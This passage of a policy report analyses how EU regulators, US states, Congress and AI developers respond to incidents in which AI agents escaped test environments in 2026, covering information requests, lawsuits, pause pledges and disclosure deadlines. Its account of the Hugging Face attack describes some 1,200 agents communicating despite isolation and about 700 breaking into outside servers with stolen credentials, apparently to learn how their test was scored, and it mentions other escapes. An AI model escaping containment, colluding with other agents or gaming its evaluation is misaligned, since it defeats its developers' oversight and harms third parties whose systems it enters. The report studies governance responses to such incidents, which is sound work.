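### The first requests

At the end of July 2026, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their escaped agents before the news became public. Euronext reports that the officials would see whether they needed to follow up "more formally". They followed up more formally within a month.

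*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Its author, Mätzler, would have seen the letters because his firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which cannot be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received them. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* dates to the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

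Virkkunen later said that the Commission had questioned roughly ten companies with the most advanced models on safety, and roughly 20 others on copyright and training data (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). The safety questions covered security, testing by outside experts, and how companies monitor their models after release. The Commission enclosed guidance on how outside testing should work. It named no recipients until October, when Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (dpa's *KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

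The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but Article 91, which covers AI models, obliges the developer to answer, and Article 101 makes failure to comply a ground for a fine. The rules differ for some AI systems, meaning products built on models. Mondaq explains that when the AI Office sends a simple request about one of those, the company need not reply and risks a fine only if its reply is false or misleading. Article 91 has no separate category for simple requests.

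The companies did answer, and on 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, this time about the incidents themselves. It asked how many there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked what the companies had changed since, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

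Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had been reporting incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A trigger based on developers' reports would therefore miss some incidents.

The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December, cites unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. They said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, so the Commission may be willing to test how far the exemption extends. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing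 the replies.

### Whether a developer should believe the threat

The AI Office is small for the job. In July it had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, Soares reports. The Commission has asked for 38 more, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them joined those two teams, the teams would have 110 people between them. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

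A few dozen people can investigate two or three developers properly, but they also have to read more than 30 companies' answers, and each of the big developers can hire more lawyers than the AI Office has. Outsiders can help a little through the channels the AI Office has opened for whistleblowers, for complaints and for companies that build on other developers' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The office is also building secure environments to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission could then more easily threaten a developer with an evaluation, since it would have somewhere to carry it out.

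Before the Commission had acted, researchers and campaigners worried that it would be too timid. In a letter published in July, they urged its leaders to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve" and argued that the whole regime's credibility depended on using penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She has a point, since nearly all of the Commission's cases are still to come.

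Four months after the powers took effect, the Commission had sent two rounds of questions. In November, a second open letter, which Uuk summarises, asked EU leaders to make sure that evaluations, market removal and fines would follow. The signatories also wanted the EU to be able to verify what developers report about themselves.

American pressure makes the harsher measures harder to use. President Trump threatened the EU over its €890 million fine on Google and accused it of "robbing" American companies. In the earlier game between the regulator and the developer, retaliation would increase the regulator's loss from punishing the developer. It would also hurt European exporters who have nothing to do with AI, and they would quickly complain to their national governments.

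Even so, the Google case is mildly encouraging for the Commission. Etailment reports that in September Google changed its search results to stop favouring its own services. The fine may have worked despite Trump's warning, although Google could have had other reasons. The Commission also sent its first requests to AI developers only weeks after that warning. But asking questions is easy, and doesn't show whether the Commission would recall an American model. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that EU officials hope Trump will be more open to global AI rules now that his opponents have won both chambers of Congress. He is still president, though, and Bloomberg notes that formal investigations could raise tensions again.

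The threat is probably believable for the mildest measures but doubtful for the most severe. If a developer ignored a request for information, the Commission could prove it from its own correspondence, and a fine for that would be hard to call an attack on American technology. Withdrawing a popular model from the market would raise the legal doubts, the staff shortage and the risk of retaliation all at once.

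### The case for starting gently

No developer is known to have refused the Commission anything yet. OpenAI and Anthropic reported their incidents and answered the first questions. Ayres and Braithwaite would keep a company that does this at the bottom of the pyramid. A fine at this stage might also discourage other developers from reporting incidents.

The AI Office also had a working relationship to protect. According to the European Commission, it held technical talks with developers for a year before its enforcement powers began, about how they assess and reduce systemic risks, and most of the relevant developers signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. Mätzler describes the office's approach in that period as very cooperative, and an official told Soares that it wanted to continue a "constructive dialogue". With 72 people in its two main teams, the office will learn more from engineers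 who talk freely than from ones who answer through lawyers. But goodwill doesn't extend to every developer. X signed only the code's chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

Under the law, the AI Office can evaluate a model for compliance only after the developer's answers have proved insufficient. A careful record will also help the Commission if the case reaches the Court of Justice. The Pentagon had only a four-page memorandum to show the court in California. If the Commission lost its first case over the research exemption, all developers would learn that it could not regulate their tests.

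These are good reasons to begin with questions, but not to leave the next step undecided. Bloomberg's report on 4 December came 102 days after the first requests on 24 August. At a daily risk of 0.1%, the invented developer would have had about a 10% chance of a disaster in that time. The Commission had sent only requests for information, so it had not yet used its power to make either company change or stop anything.

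The Commission could commit to a response in advance without being harsh. When it sends a request, it could announce that a late or incomplete answer will lead to an evaluation within 30 days, and it could consult the AI Board beforehand to avoid delaying the evaluation. Articles 91 and 92 do not appear to forbid this. Developers would know the consequence of refusing before they decided how to respond, and the policy would not disadvantage those that answered properly.

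## What American states and the federal government can do

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, so an American developer that ignores a safety warning faces more legal risk from the states. California, New York and Illinois have laws written for frontier developers. But when California sued OpenAI in November 2026, it based its case on unfair competition and public nuisance law, both much older than AI.

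### What the state laws punish

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue for up to $1 million per violation. A developer violates the law if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, fails to report a serious incident, or breaks its own safety framework.

Ignoring a warning is not on that list. In the invented case, the developer could refuse to stop its tests without breaking SB 53, unless its framework had promised to test only in sealed environments. This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks that promise little. The reporting duty covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone. But if agents break into another company's computers and hurt nobody, the developer may have to report it only if the agents also deceived the developer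 in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The attorney general can seek these penalties from developers that fail to submit required reports or that make false statements. Illinois has its own law, SB 315. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, Democrats in Congress want to protect state safeguards, including those in Illinois, California and New York, from a federal override.

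These penalties are small for a frontier developer. A developer that stood to gain $1.5 billion by carrying on would still profit after paying the maximum penalty for 1,000 violations of SB 53. New York's penalty for repeat violations is higher, but it would still take about 500 of those violations to cancel the gain. SB 53 also does not let California stop a model, so unless the proposed shutdown power becomes law, the state has to persuade a judge to stop it under another law.

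### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that should have had no internet connection. Agents running on the models got out and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to enter Hugging Face's servers, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The attack lasted about two and a half days. METR later investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

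OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. It says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days afterward. California considers this damning in itself. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards when it trains and experiments with models.

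OpenAI has a reason to remove a model's safeguards, since nobody can measure how well the model hacks if it refuses to try. But a developer that does this depends entirely on the test environment and the people watching it. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. That admission is probably the best evidence so far that someone inside the company had foreseen the problem.

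The evidence on the missed signs is harder to judge. The complaint says OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the attack. But The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI and others identified many similar incidents only later. If OpenAI didn't know about an incident in June, its monitoring was poor, but it hadn't ignored a warning. To prove it ignored one, the state would need to show who saw what before the attack, probably from the company's messages and logs.

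### The subpoena and the lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and, at the end of that month, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, which also covered the company's other security incidents and risks. He said developers must ensure that their models do not carry out cyberattacks "either during model testing and development or once models are placed into service" (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He was therefore claiming authority over tests, which the EU's AI Act may not cover.

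OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. The state says it got little else. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the complaint, which describes the reply as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. KPBS reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

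OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively, and points out that it published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. Both accounts could be true, because OpenAI could have published a great deal about one attack while withholding details of 79 others. A judge can settle much of this dispute by comparing the state's questions with OpenAI's answers.

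Bonta sued on 16 November, 47 days after serving the subpoena. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of having "misled and endangered the public". The lawsuit gives Bonta another way to get answers, since a judge can punish a party that withholds evidence.

The state makes two main claims. The first is that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight, then tested dangerous models without them. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state has to show that this harm outweighs the social value of the testing, and it argues that unsafe testing has too little value to justify the risk to businesses,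 public institutions and internet users.

### What a court could order

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists the remedies the state wants, including an order to stop the unlawful practices, the return of money or property gained through them, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

The size of the penalty depends on how a judge counts violations. Counting each of the 80 losses of control once, for the two named defendants, gives

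80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

That would be insignificant to OpenAI, but the state also alleges deception, and a court can count each misleading statement as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh. The courts had counted roughly 240,000 violations at $1,250 each. At the higher rate that applies to OpenAI, a penalty of $1.5 billion would require 300,000 violations by each of the two defendants.

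Making a developer surrender its profits from the offence would be a better fit, since the penalty would grow with the gain. That alone would not deter a developer with even a small chance of escaping the penalty, because it would still expect to profit. The amount would also be difficult to calculate, because OpenAI did not sell the attack. The state would have to work out how much the company earned by testing faster or more cheaply than it should have.

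An injunction could change OpenAI's conduct sooner, and California has obtained one quickly before. In May 2020 Xavier Becerra, then attorney general and now governor-elect, joined three cities in suing Uber and Lyft for treating their drivers as contractors. In August a judge in the same San Francisco court ordered the companies to stop. They threatened to suspend their services in the state, an appeals court put the order on hold, and in November voters approved a legal exemption the companies had campaigned for.

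No court has yet ruled that OpenAI broke the law or created a nuisance, as IBTimes UK notes. Bonta continues to press his case in public. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* quotes his newsletter from the following Sunday, in which he wrote that the company had "disregarded red flags".

### Whether the suit makes warnings more believable

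OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, objects that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has found. The objection has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems hacked into places they should not have. But OpenAI's case is the best known and involves hundreds of agents, and a state with limited staff has to begin with one company. The objection would be much stronger if California took no interest in Anthropic and Meta.

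More worrying, the suit may discourage developers from being honest. OpenAI supplied the figure of 80, which Bonta now quotes in public as "80 known incidents". The next developer subpoenaed may decide to count less carefully. The state could reduce this problem by seeking much lower penalties for incidents that a developer reported promptly and in full.

California's suit also shows that the state will act against a company that matters to its budget. According to the L.A. Times, the state attracted $366 billion of venture capital for AI in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a multi-billion-dollar deficit into a surplus. A developer that thought the state depended too much on the industry to sue now has reason to reconsider. But suing for an injunction is much easier than shutting down a model that people use, so the suit is weaker evidence of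 whether California would do that.

Bonta did not decide this response in advance, at least not publicly. He could have set a deadline for answering the subpoena and announced that he would seek an order halting the tests if the answers were incomplete. This would have had almost no downside for him and might have produced the list of incidents without a lawsuit.

### Other requests to the courts

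Other plaintiffs want judges to restrict development directly. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* describes several of their requests, and Anthropic has proposed two new procedures:

| Who | What a court would order | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Florida's attorney general | OpenAI may not develop new models without outside oversight | Asked in September. The motion was still pending in mid-November |
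| Eight other states | OpenAI may not develop self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models share human values | Sued in October |
| Four nonprofits | Five developers may not develop or deploy anything more capable than their best current model | Sued on 12 November |
| Anthropic's proposal to California | A developer must pause a model that poses a near-term risk of catastrophe, if the attorney general asks | A letter to the governor |
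| Anthropic's proposal to Congress | A developer must suspend a model that poses an imminent risk of catastrophe, if the Commerce Department asks | A draft bill |

Florida's request is easier to carry out than those of the eight states or the nonprofits, because a judge can check whether an outside overseer is in place. Nobody knows how to prove that a model shares human values, so an order requiring proof would amount to a ban. OpenAI replied to Florida's request by saying that it had already paused training its most capable models.

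The nonprofits suing all five developers are Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. Like Bonta, they allege unfair competition and public nuisance. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that they also cite a California law that bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. Much of their evidence comes from the developers. They quote a filing to the American securities regulator, made two days before they sued, in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

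Unlike Bonta, the advocacy groups are private plaintiffs, who since 2004 have been able to use the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property themselves. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports the groups' argument that they meet this requirement because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this one may succeed too.

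A court is less likely to order the freeze itself. A judge would have to decide what "more capable" means for a model that is better at biology and worse at programming. California judges can also decline to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complex economic policy, and a freeze on five of the country's most valuable companies would be exactly that.

### Anthropic's two proposals

In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 15 October, responding to his order on AI safety, Anthropic proposed letting courts pause a model if there was a near-term risk of catastrophic harm (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block*). Independent evaluators would report risks to the attorney general, who could ask a court to stop the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it. Anthropic agreed that every leading developer should be able to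 shut its models down quickly, but warned that a law concerned only with shutdowns could give a false sense of security. It also supported smaller steps, such as turning off one agent or cutting off one customer's access.

OpenAI sent its own recommendations five days later. It supported shutdown controls and auditors who work inside the companies, but not court orders to block risky models. A fallback plan needs those court orders most, because a shutdown control does little if the developer refuses to use it.

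Going to court before acting protects developers from bad decisions but takes time. Suppose the evaluators need three days to report, the state's lawyers four to prepare and the judge three to decide. At a daily risk of 0.5%, the chance of a disaster in those ten days is about 5%. The lawyers could cut much of the delay by drafting the request beforehand.

Anthropic has also circulated a federal bill with a similar procedure. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk on the scale that SB 53 defines as catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

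The federal draft is weaker than the letter in one respect, which is how evaluators would be paid. In California, Anthropic wants developers to pay auditors through a state-run fund. The federal draft would let developers pay evaluators directly, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that hoped for another contract would still have a reason to be lenient.

The draft would also forbid any other federal agency or official to suspend a model. Anthropic has an interest in this after the Commerce Department's order in June. Under its bill, the department would have had to show a judge its evidence first. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out that the people who wrote the thresholds work in the industry the bill would regulate. But a procedure that suits Anthropic can still be good, and a judge's approval would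 have protected the government from the accusation that it was punishing a critic.

The requirement that the risk be imminent is a bigger weakness. A judge might well refuse to call a 0.5% chance of an escape imminent, even though that chance justified a week's halt in the invented case.

### The White House Accord and the FTC

On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but KPBS describes it as nonbinding.

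In terms of the earlier game, the accord therefore makes a demand but has no sanction for a company that breaks it. The company might lose President Trump's favour, which matters if it wants federal contracts, but he may not want to punish a company he relies on to stay ahead of China.

A company can still face legal consequences for breaking a promise it made to the public. Bonta's suit alleges that OpenAI's statements about safety were deceptive, and a state could make the same claim against a company that announced an outside audit and then cancelled it. This works only for specific promises, and it gives companies a reason to avoid making them.

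The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, could bring a similar case. One of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and then seek a penalty if the company breaks it. In 2025 the maximum was about $53,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counted separately. The invented developer gains about €7 million for each day it keeps testing, so a daily fine of that size would hardly affect it.

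### The federal case against binding rules

The administration mainly argues that a federal rule would slow American developers but not their Chinese competitors. If a Chinese company then took the lead, no American court could reach the developer of the most dangerous models. The administration also wants to protect an AI boom that technology leaders say is driving the economy. Companies add that complying with different rules in every state is expensive.

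This is a serious argument against a freeze, which could set American developers back years, but a much weaker one against an order to seal one test environment. A few weeks' delay would barely reduce a developer's lead, and agents that break into American companies do not help the country compete. The argument also assumes that Chinese developers would carry on regardless, but a government could try to change that by negotiating.

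The administration's actions against Anthropic in February and June showed that it is willing to use harsh measures against developers without first publishing a rule for when it will use them. The threat of such measures burdens developers but gives the public little of the deterrence that a published rule would provide.

### Bills in Congress

The House's FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in the summer, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. That power might not cover the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing them, so the final text would need to include testing and internal use. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports. Senate majority leader John Thune has drafted another bill on catastrophic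 risks with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar.

Anthropic's draft would override the same kinds of state rules as the FRONTIER Act would. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", so its position depends on whether its own bill is strong enough to replace state laws. Bonta's office says it has opposed three federal attempts to prevent states from regulating AI. In September he joined attorneys general from both parties in asking Congress to regulate large models and their developers immediately.

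Democrats won control of Congress in November and have stressed the need to regulate AI. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that the current Congress has not passed by early January. Trump has expressed some openness to more guardrails, according to Boston 25 News, but he could veto a bill, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

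## What developers, researchers and suppliers commit themselves to

Until a law lets officials stop a dangerous model quickly, the developer usually decides whether to stop it. Most frontier developers have said in advance when they would stop. Outsiders make commitments too. For example, researchers who look for software flaws have worked to a published deadline for more than ten years.

### Promises that developers enforce themselves

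An if-then commitment, like a regulator's plan, has a trigger and a response. In the invented case, the developer might promise to suspend its tests if a model reached the internet from the test environment. Such a promise can halt testing sooner than a regulator could, because the developer's staff see the evidence first. Managers may also find it harder to argue against a rule they agreed to before they got busy.

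The weak point of these commitments is that the developer judges whether its own trigger has been met, and usually nobody else can punish it for judging wrongly. Suppose the model sends one unexplained request to an outside computer. An engineer thinks the model has escaped, while a manager with €1.5 billion at stake thinks the request is a logging error. Both may be sincere, but the manager probably makes the final decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes OpenAI's framework: "Leadership is responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks."

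Outsiders cannot observe some triggers, such as a change in what a developer believes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he expects Anthropic to notice if this belief is wrong and then stop.

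In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a more specific promise. It would stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building human-level AI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but OpenAI itself would estimate that chance.

Under California's SB 53, the state can sue a developer that breaks its own framework. However, the compliance framework Anthropic published in December 2025 is separate from its main safety policy and less comprehensive. thezvi worries that developers can write one document for the law and another that they follow. If courts enforce only the legal document, the stricter promises in the other will remain voluntary.

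### How firmly twelve developers promise to stop

Researchers at SaferAI scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the developer promises to halt development when it cannot put the necessary safeguards in place. One researcher scored each framework from 0% to 100%, giving more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider", and two others reviewed the scores.

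| Score for promising to halt | Developers |
|---|---|
| 50% | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI |
| 25% | Amazon, G42, Magic, Microsoft, NVIDIA |
| 10% | Google DeepMind, Naver |
| 0% | Cohere |

A score of 50% means a partial commitment with important gaps. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at its critical threshold, but does not say whether it would withdraw a model that people already use. Meta promises to stop only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it could continue if a rival had released something equally dangerous. xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", which is barely a commitment. Anthropic's score is out of date because it is based on the company's May 2025 policy.

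Across all 65 criteria, scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most could improve a good deal without devising new practices.

The ratings cover what developers wrote, and their conduct may be better or worse. xAI, for example, promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, although G42 did not score especially well on this criterion. The scores are still useful to someone planning a response to a broken promise. If a developer has promised only that it "may" stop, nobody can show that it broke its word by continuing.

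### Reviews by outsiders

A developer could let an outside reviewer check whether it keeps its promises. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) explains how such a review might work. The reviewer checks whether the developer follows its framework but doesn't judge whether the framework is good enough, so a developer that promises very little could still pass.

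If the reviewer finds a breach, the developer can delay nothing, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies everywhere. Homewood and colleagues build these options into three packages:

| Package | Reviewer | What the public learns | After a breach | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | A large accounting firm | That a review took place | No delay | No fixed schedule |
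| More ambitious | An accounting firm and a firm that evaluates models | The overall result | Delay until the developer complies in a few key areas | Every 12 months |
| Comprehensive | An accounting firm and subject experts | A summary report | Delay until the developer complies in key areas | Every 12 months |

Even the comprehensive package doesn't require compliance everywhere, which is sensible, because a missing training record should not hold up a model. The minimalist package has little value as a response, because the developer could learn that it had broken its framework, carry on, and announce only that a review had taken place. A useful commitment would specify, before the review starts, the key areas and the actions that a breach in them would delay. In the invented case, the developer could agree that any breach of its rules on test environments suspends testing until the reviewer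 confirms that the problem is fixed.

A yearly review would also be too slow. If the developer opened a faulty connection the day after the reviewer left, and the risk of a disaster was 0.1% a day, the chance of one before the next review would be

1 − 0.999<sup>365</sup> ≈ 31%.

Homewood and colleagues mention event-triggered reviews as an alternative, and a missed deadline after a formal warning would be an obvious trigger.

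Developers worry that outside reviewers will leak information. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. But a developer can limit what a reviewer takes away, and employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from their managers. By 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning outside reviews.

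### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing training of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. The pledge had an exception, although people often call it unconditional. If another developer had built something equally dangerous without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards".

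Version 3 of the policy removed the promise to pause regardless of what rivals do. According to Attack of the Fanboy, Anthropic now promises to "delay" development if it thinks it is leading the race and the risk of a catastrophe is significant. Anthropic itself decides whether both conditions are met. The first condition would also weaken the promise if other developers copied it, because at most one would have to delay development at any time, and possibly none if the two leaders were level.

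Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, defended the change by saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". He has a point, since a careful developer that stops alone may only hand the lead to a careless one. Anthropic also explained its reasons at length, whereas SaferAI's researchers found no clear justification when xAI and Google DeepMind weakened parts of their frameworks in 2025.

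*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* describes the revision as Anthropic "abandoning its experiment" in governing itself. It objects that Anthropic will now do whatever it thinks right at the time, and outsiders can only decide how far to trust it. It does not argue that Anthropic has stopped caring about safety.

### The pauses of 2026

Within six months, both leading developers had paused work. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own pauses that month in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's wider pause in September, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* mentions the cancelled release that followed.

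| Date in 2026 | Developer | What it stopped | Reason, or condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Internal work on its Astra model that did not meet new controls. Training to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks | The new controls, after the attack on Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier kinds of training for several weeks | Work on security and alignment, after its models broke into three organisations |
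| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | OpenAI had to be confident in additional safeguards |
| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authority |
| November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model, from November to January | Anthropic had to be satisfied with its progress on safety |

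In each case, the developer decided when to stop and what would be enough to start again. Nobody outside the company seems to have had the power to block a restart. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with the same access as employees. thezvi reports that the evaluators have not received all of that access, partly because developers want to protect their intellectual property.

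METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in the autumn to measure how fast the company was improving its models. It estimated that their performance on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR's researchers thought AI itself was responsible for much of the acceleration. That finding supports the case for slowing down, but outsiders can't use it to judge whether Anthropic will be ready to resume in January.

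OpenAI's August pauses come closest to following a written rule. Its framework promised a halt at the critical threshold, and on 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that threshold in hacking. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had, and two days later it began releasing the model with restrictions. OpenAI may have kept its promise, but it decided for itself both that the threshold had been reached and that its safeguards were good enough to release the model. No published rule clearly required the other pauses.

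Anthropic's November delay, which did not follow an incident, will last at least six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and set up computers that better protect its model weights. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial", given that the leading American developers are seldom more than a few months apart.

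These pauses weaken the view that a developer which drops its pledge will never stop. But they came during a summer and autumn of break-ins, investigations and lawsuits, and nobody knows what the same companies would do in a quieter year. A voluntary pause is a sunk cost, so it reveals something about the developer's priorities but doesn't bind it next time. The pause may not even have cost Anthropic much. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, although other news could have moved them.

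Anthropic also announced that after it trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model for research into making future models more capable. The rule is experimental, and Anthropic decides which models count. Outsiders could eventually check whether Anthropic followed it, though, because the dates when training ended and research use began are much easier to verify than a level of confidence.

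### Google's 90-day deadline

Project Zero is a team that Google set up in 2014 to find security flaws in widely used software. When it finds one, it tells the vendor privately and allows 90 days for a fix. If the vendor misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes the technical details. If the vendor fixes the flaw in time, Project Zero normally waits until 30 days after the fix to publish, so that users can install it first.

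The rule has a few exceptions. A vendor can have 14 more days if it has a fix on the way. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days. Project Zero can also change the dates in extreme circumstances. It reported the processor flaws behind the Spectre and Meltdown attacks in June 2017, but the public did not hear about them until January 2018 because so many companies had to prepare fixes.

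In January 2015 Project Zero published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft planned to release a fix. Microsoft, which had asked it to wait, complained that customers might suffer. A month later Project Zero introduced the 14-day extension. Other vendors had learned that it would keep to its deadline even when that looked unreasonable, and the extension removed the cases where keeping to it was least reasonable.

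Google's figures for 346 flaws reported between 2019 and 2021 suggest that vendors take the deadline seriously. Vendors fixed 294 (85%) within 90 days and another 34 during the extension, for a total of 95% on time, and missed the deadline on 18. The figures do not measure how many flaws vendors would have fixed without a deadline. Even so, a regulator would be doing very well if developers met its demands on time at that rate.

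The threat is believable for several reasons. The trigger is a date, so nobody has to argue about whether it has passed. The researchers can carry out the response without a court or minister, and publishing takes little effort. They have also faced the same decision hundreds of times, which gives them a reputation to protect.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing each report within a week of sending it. The announcement names the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but gives no technical details. The main purpose is to alert other companies that build on the flawed software. The announcement also lets the public see that a vendor has received a warning, which makes it harder for the vendor or Project Zero to let the deadline pass quietly.

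### Deadlines for flaws in AI

AI researchers have already borrowed the 90-day rule. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat one word forever, would eventually print text from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* about 90 days later. They warned that blocking this request was easier than stopping a model from memorising its training data.

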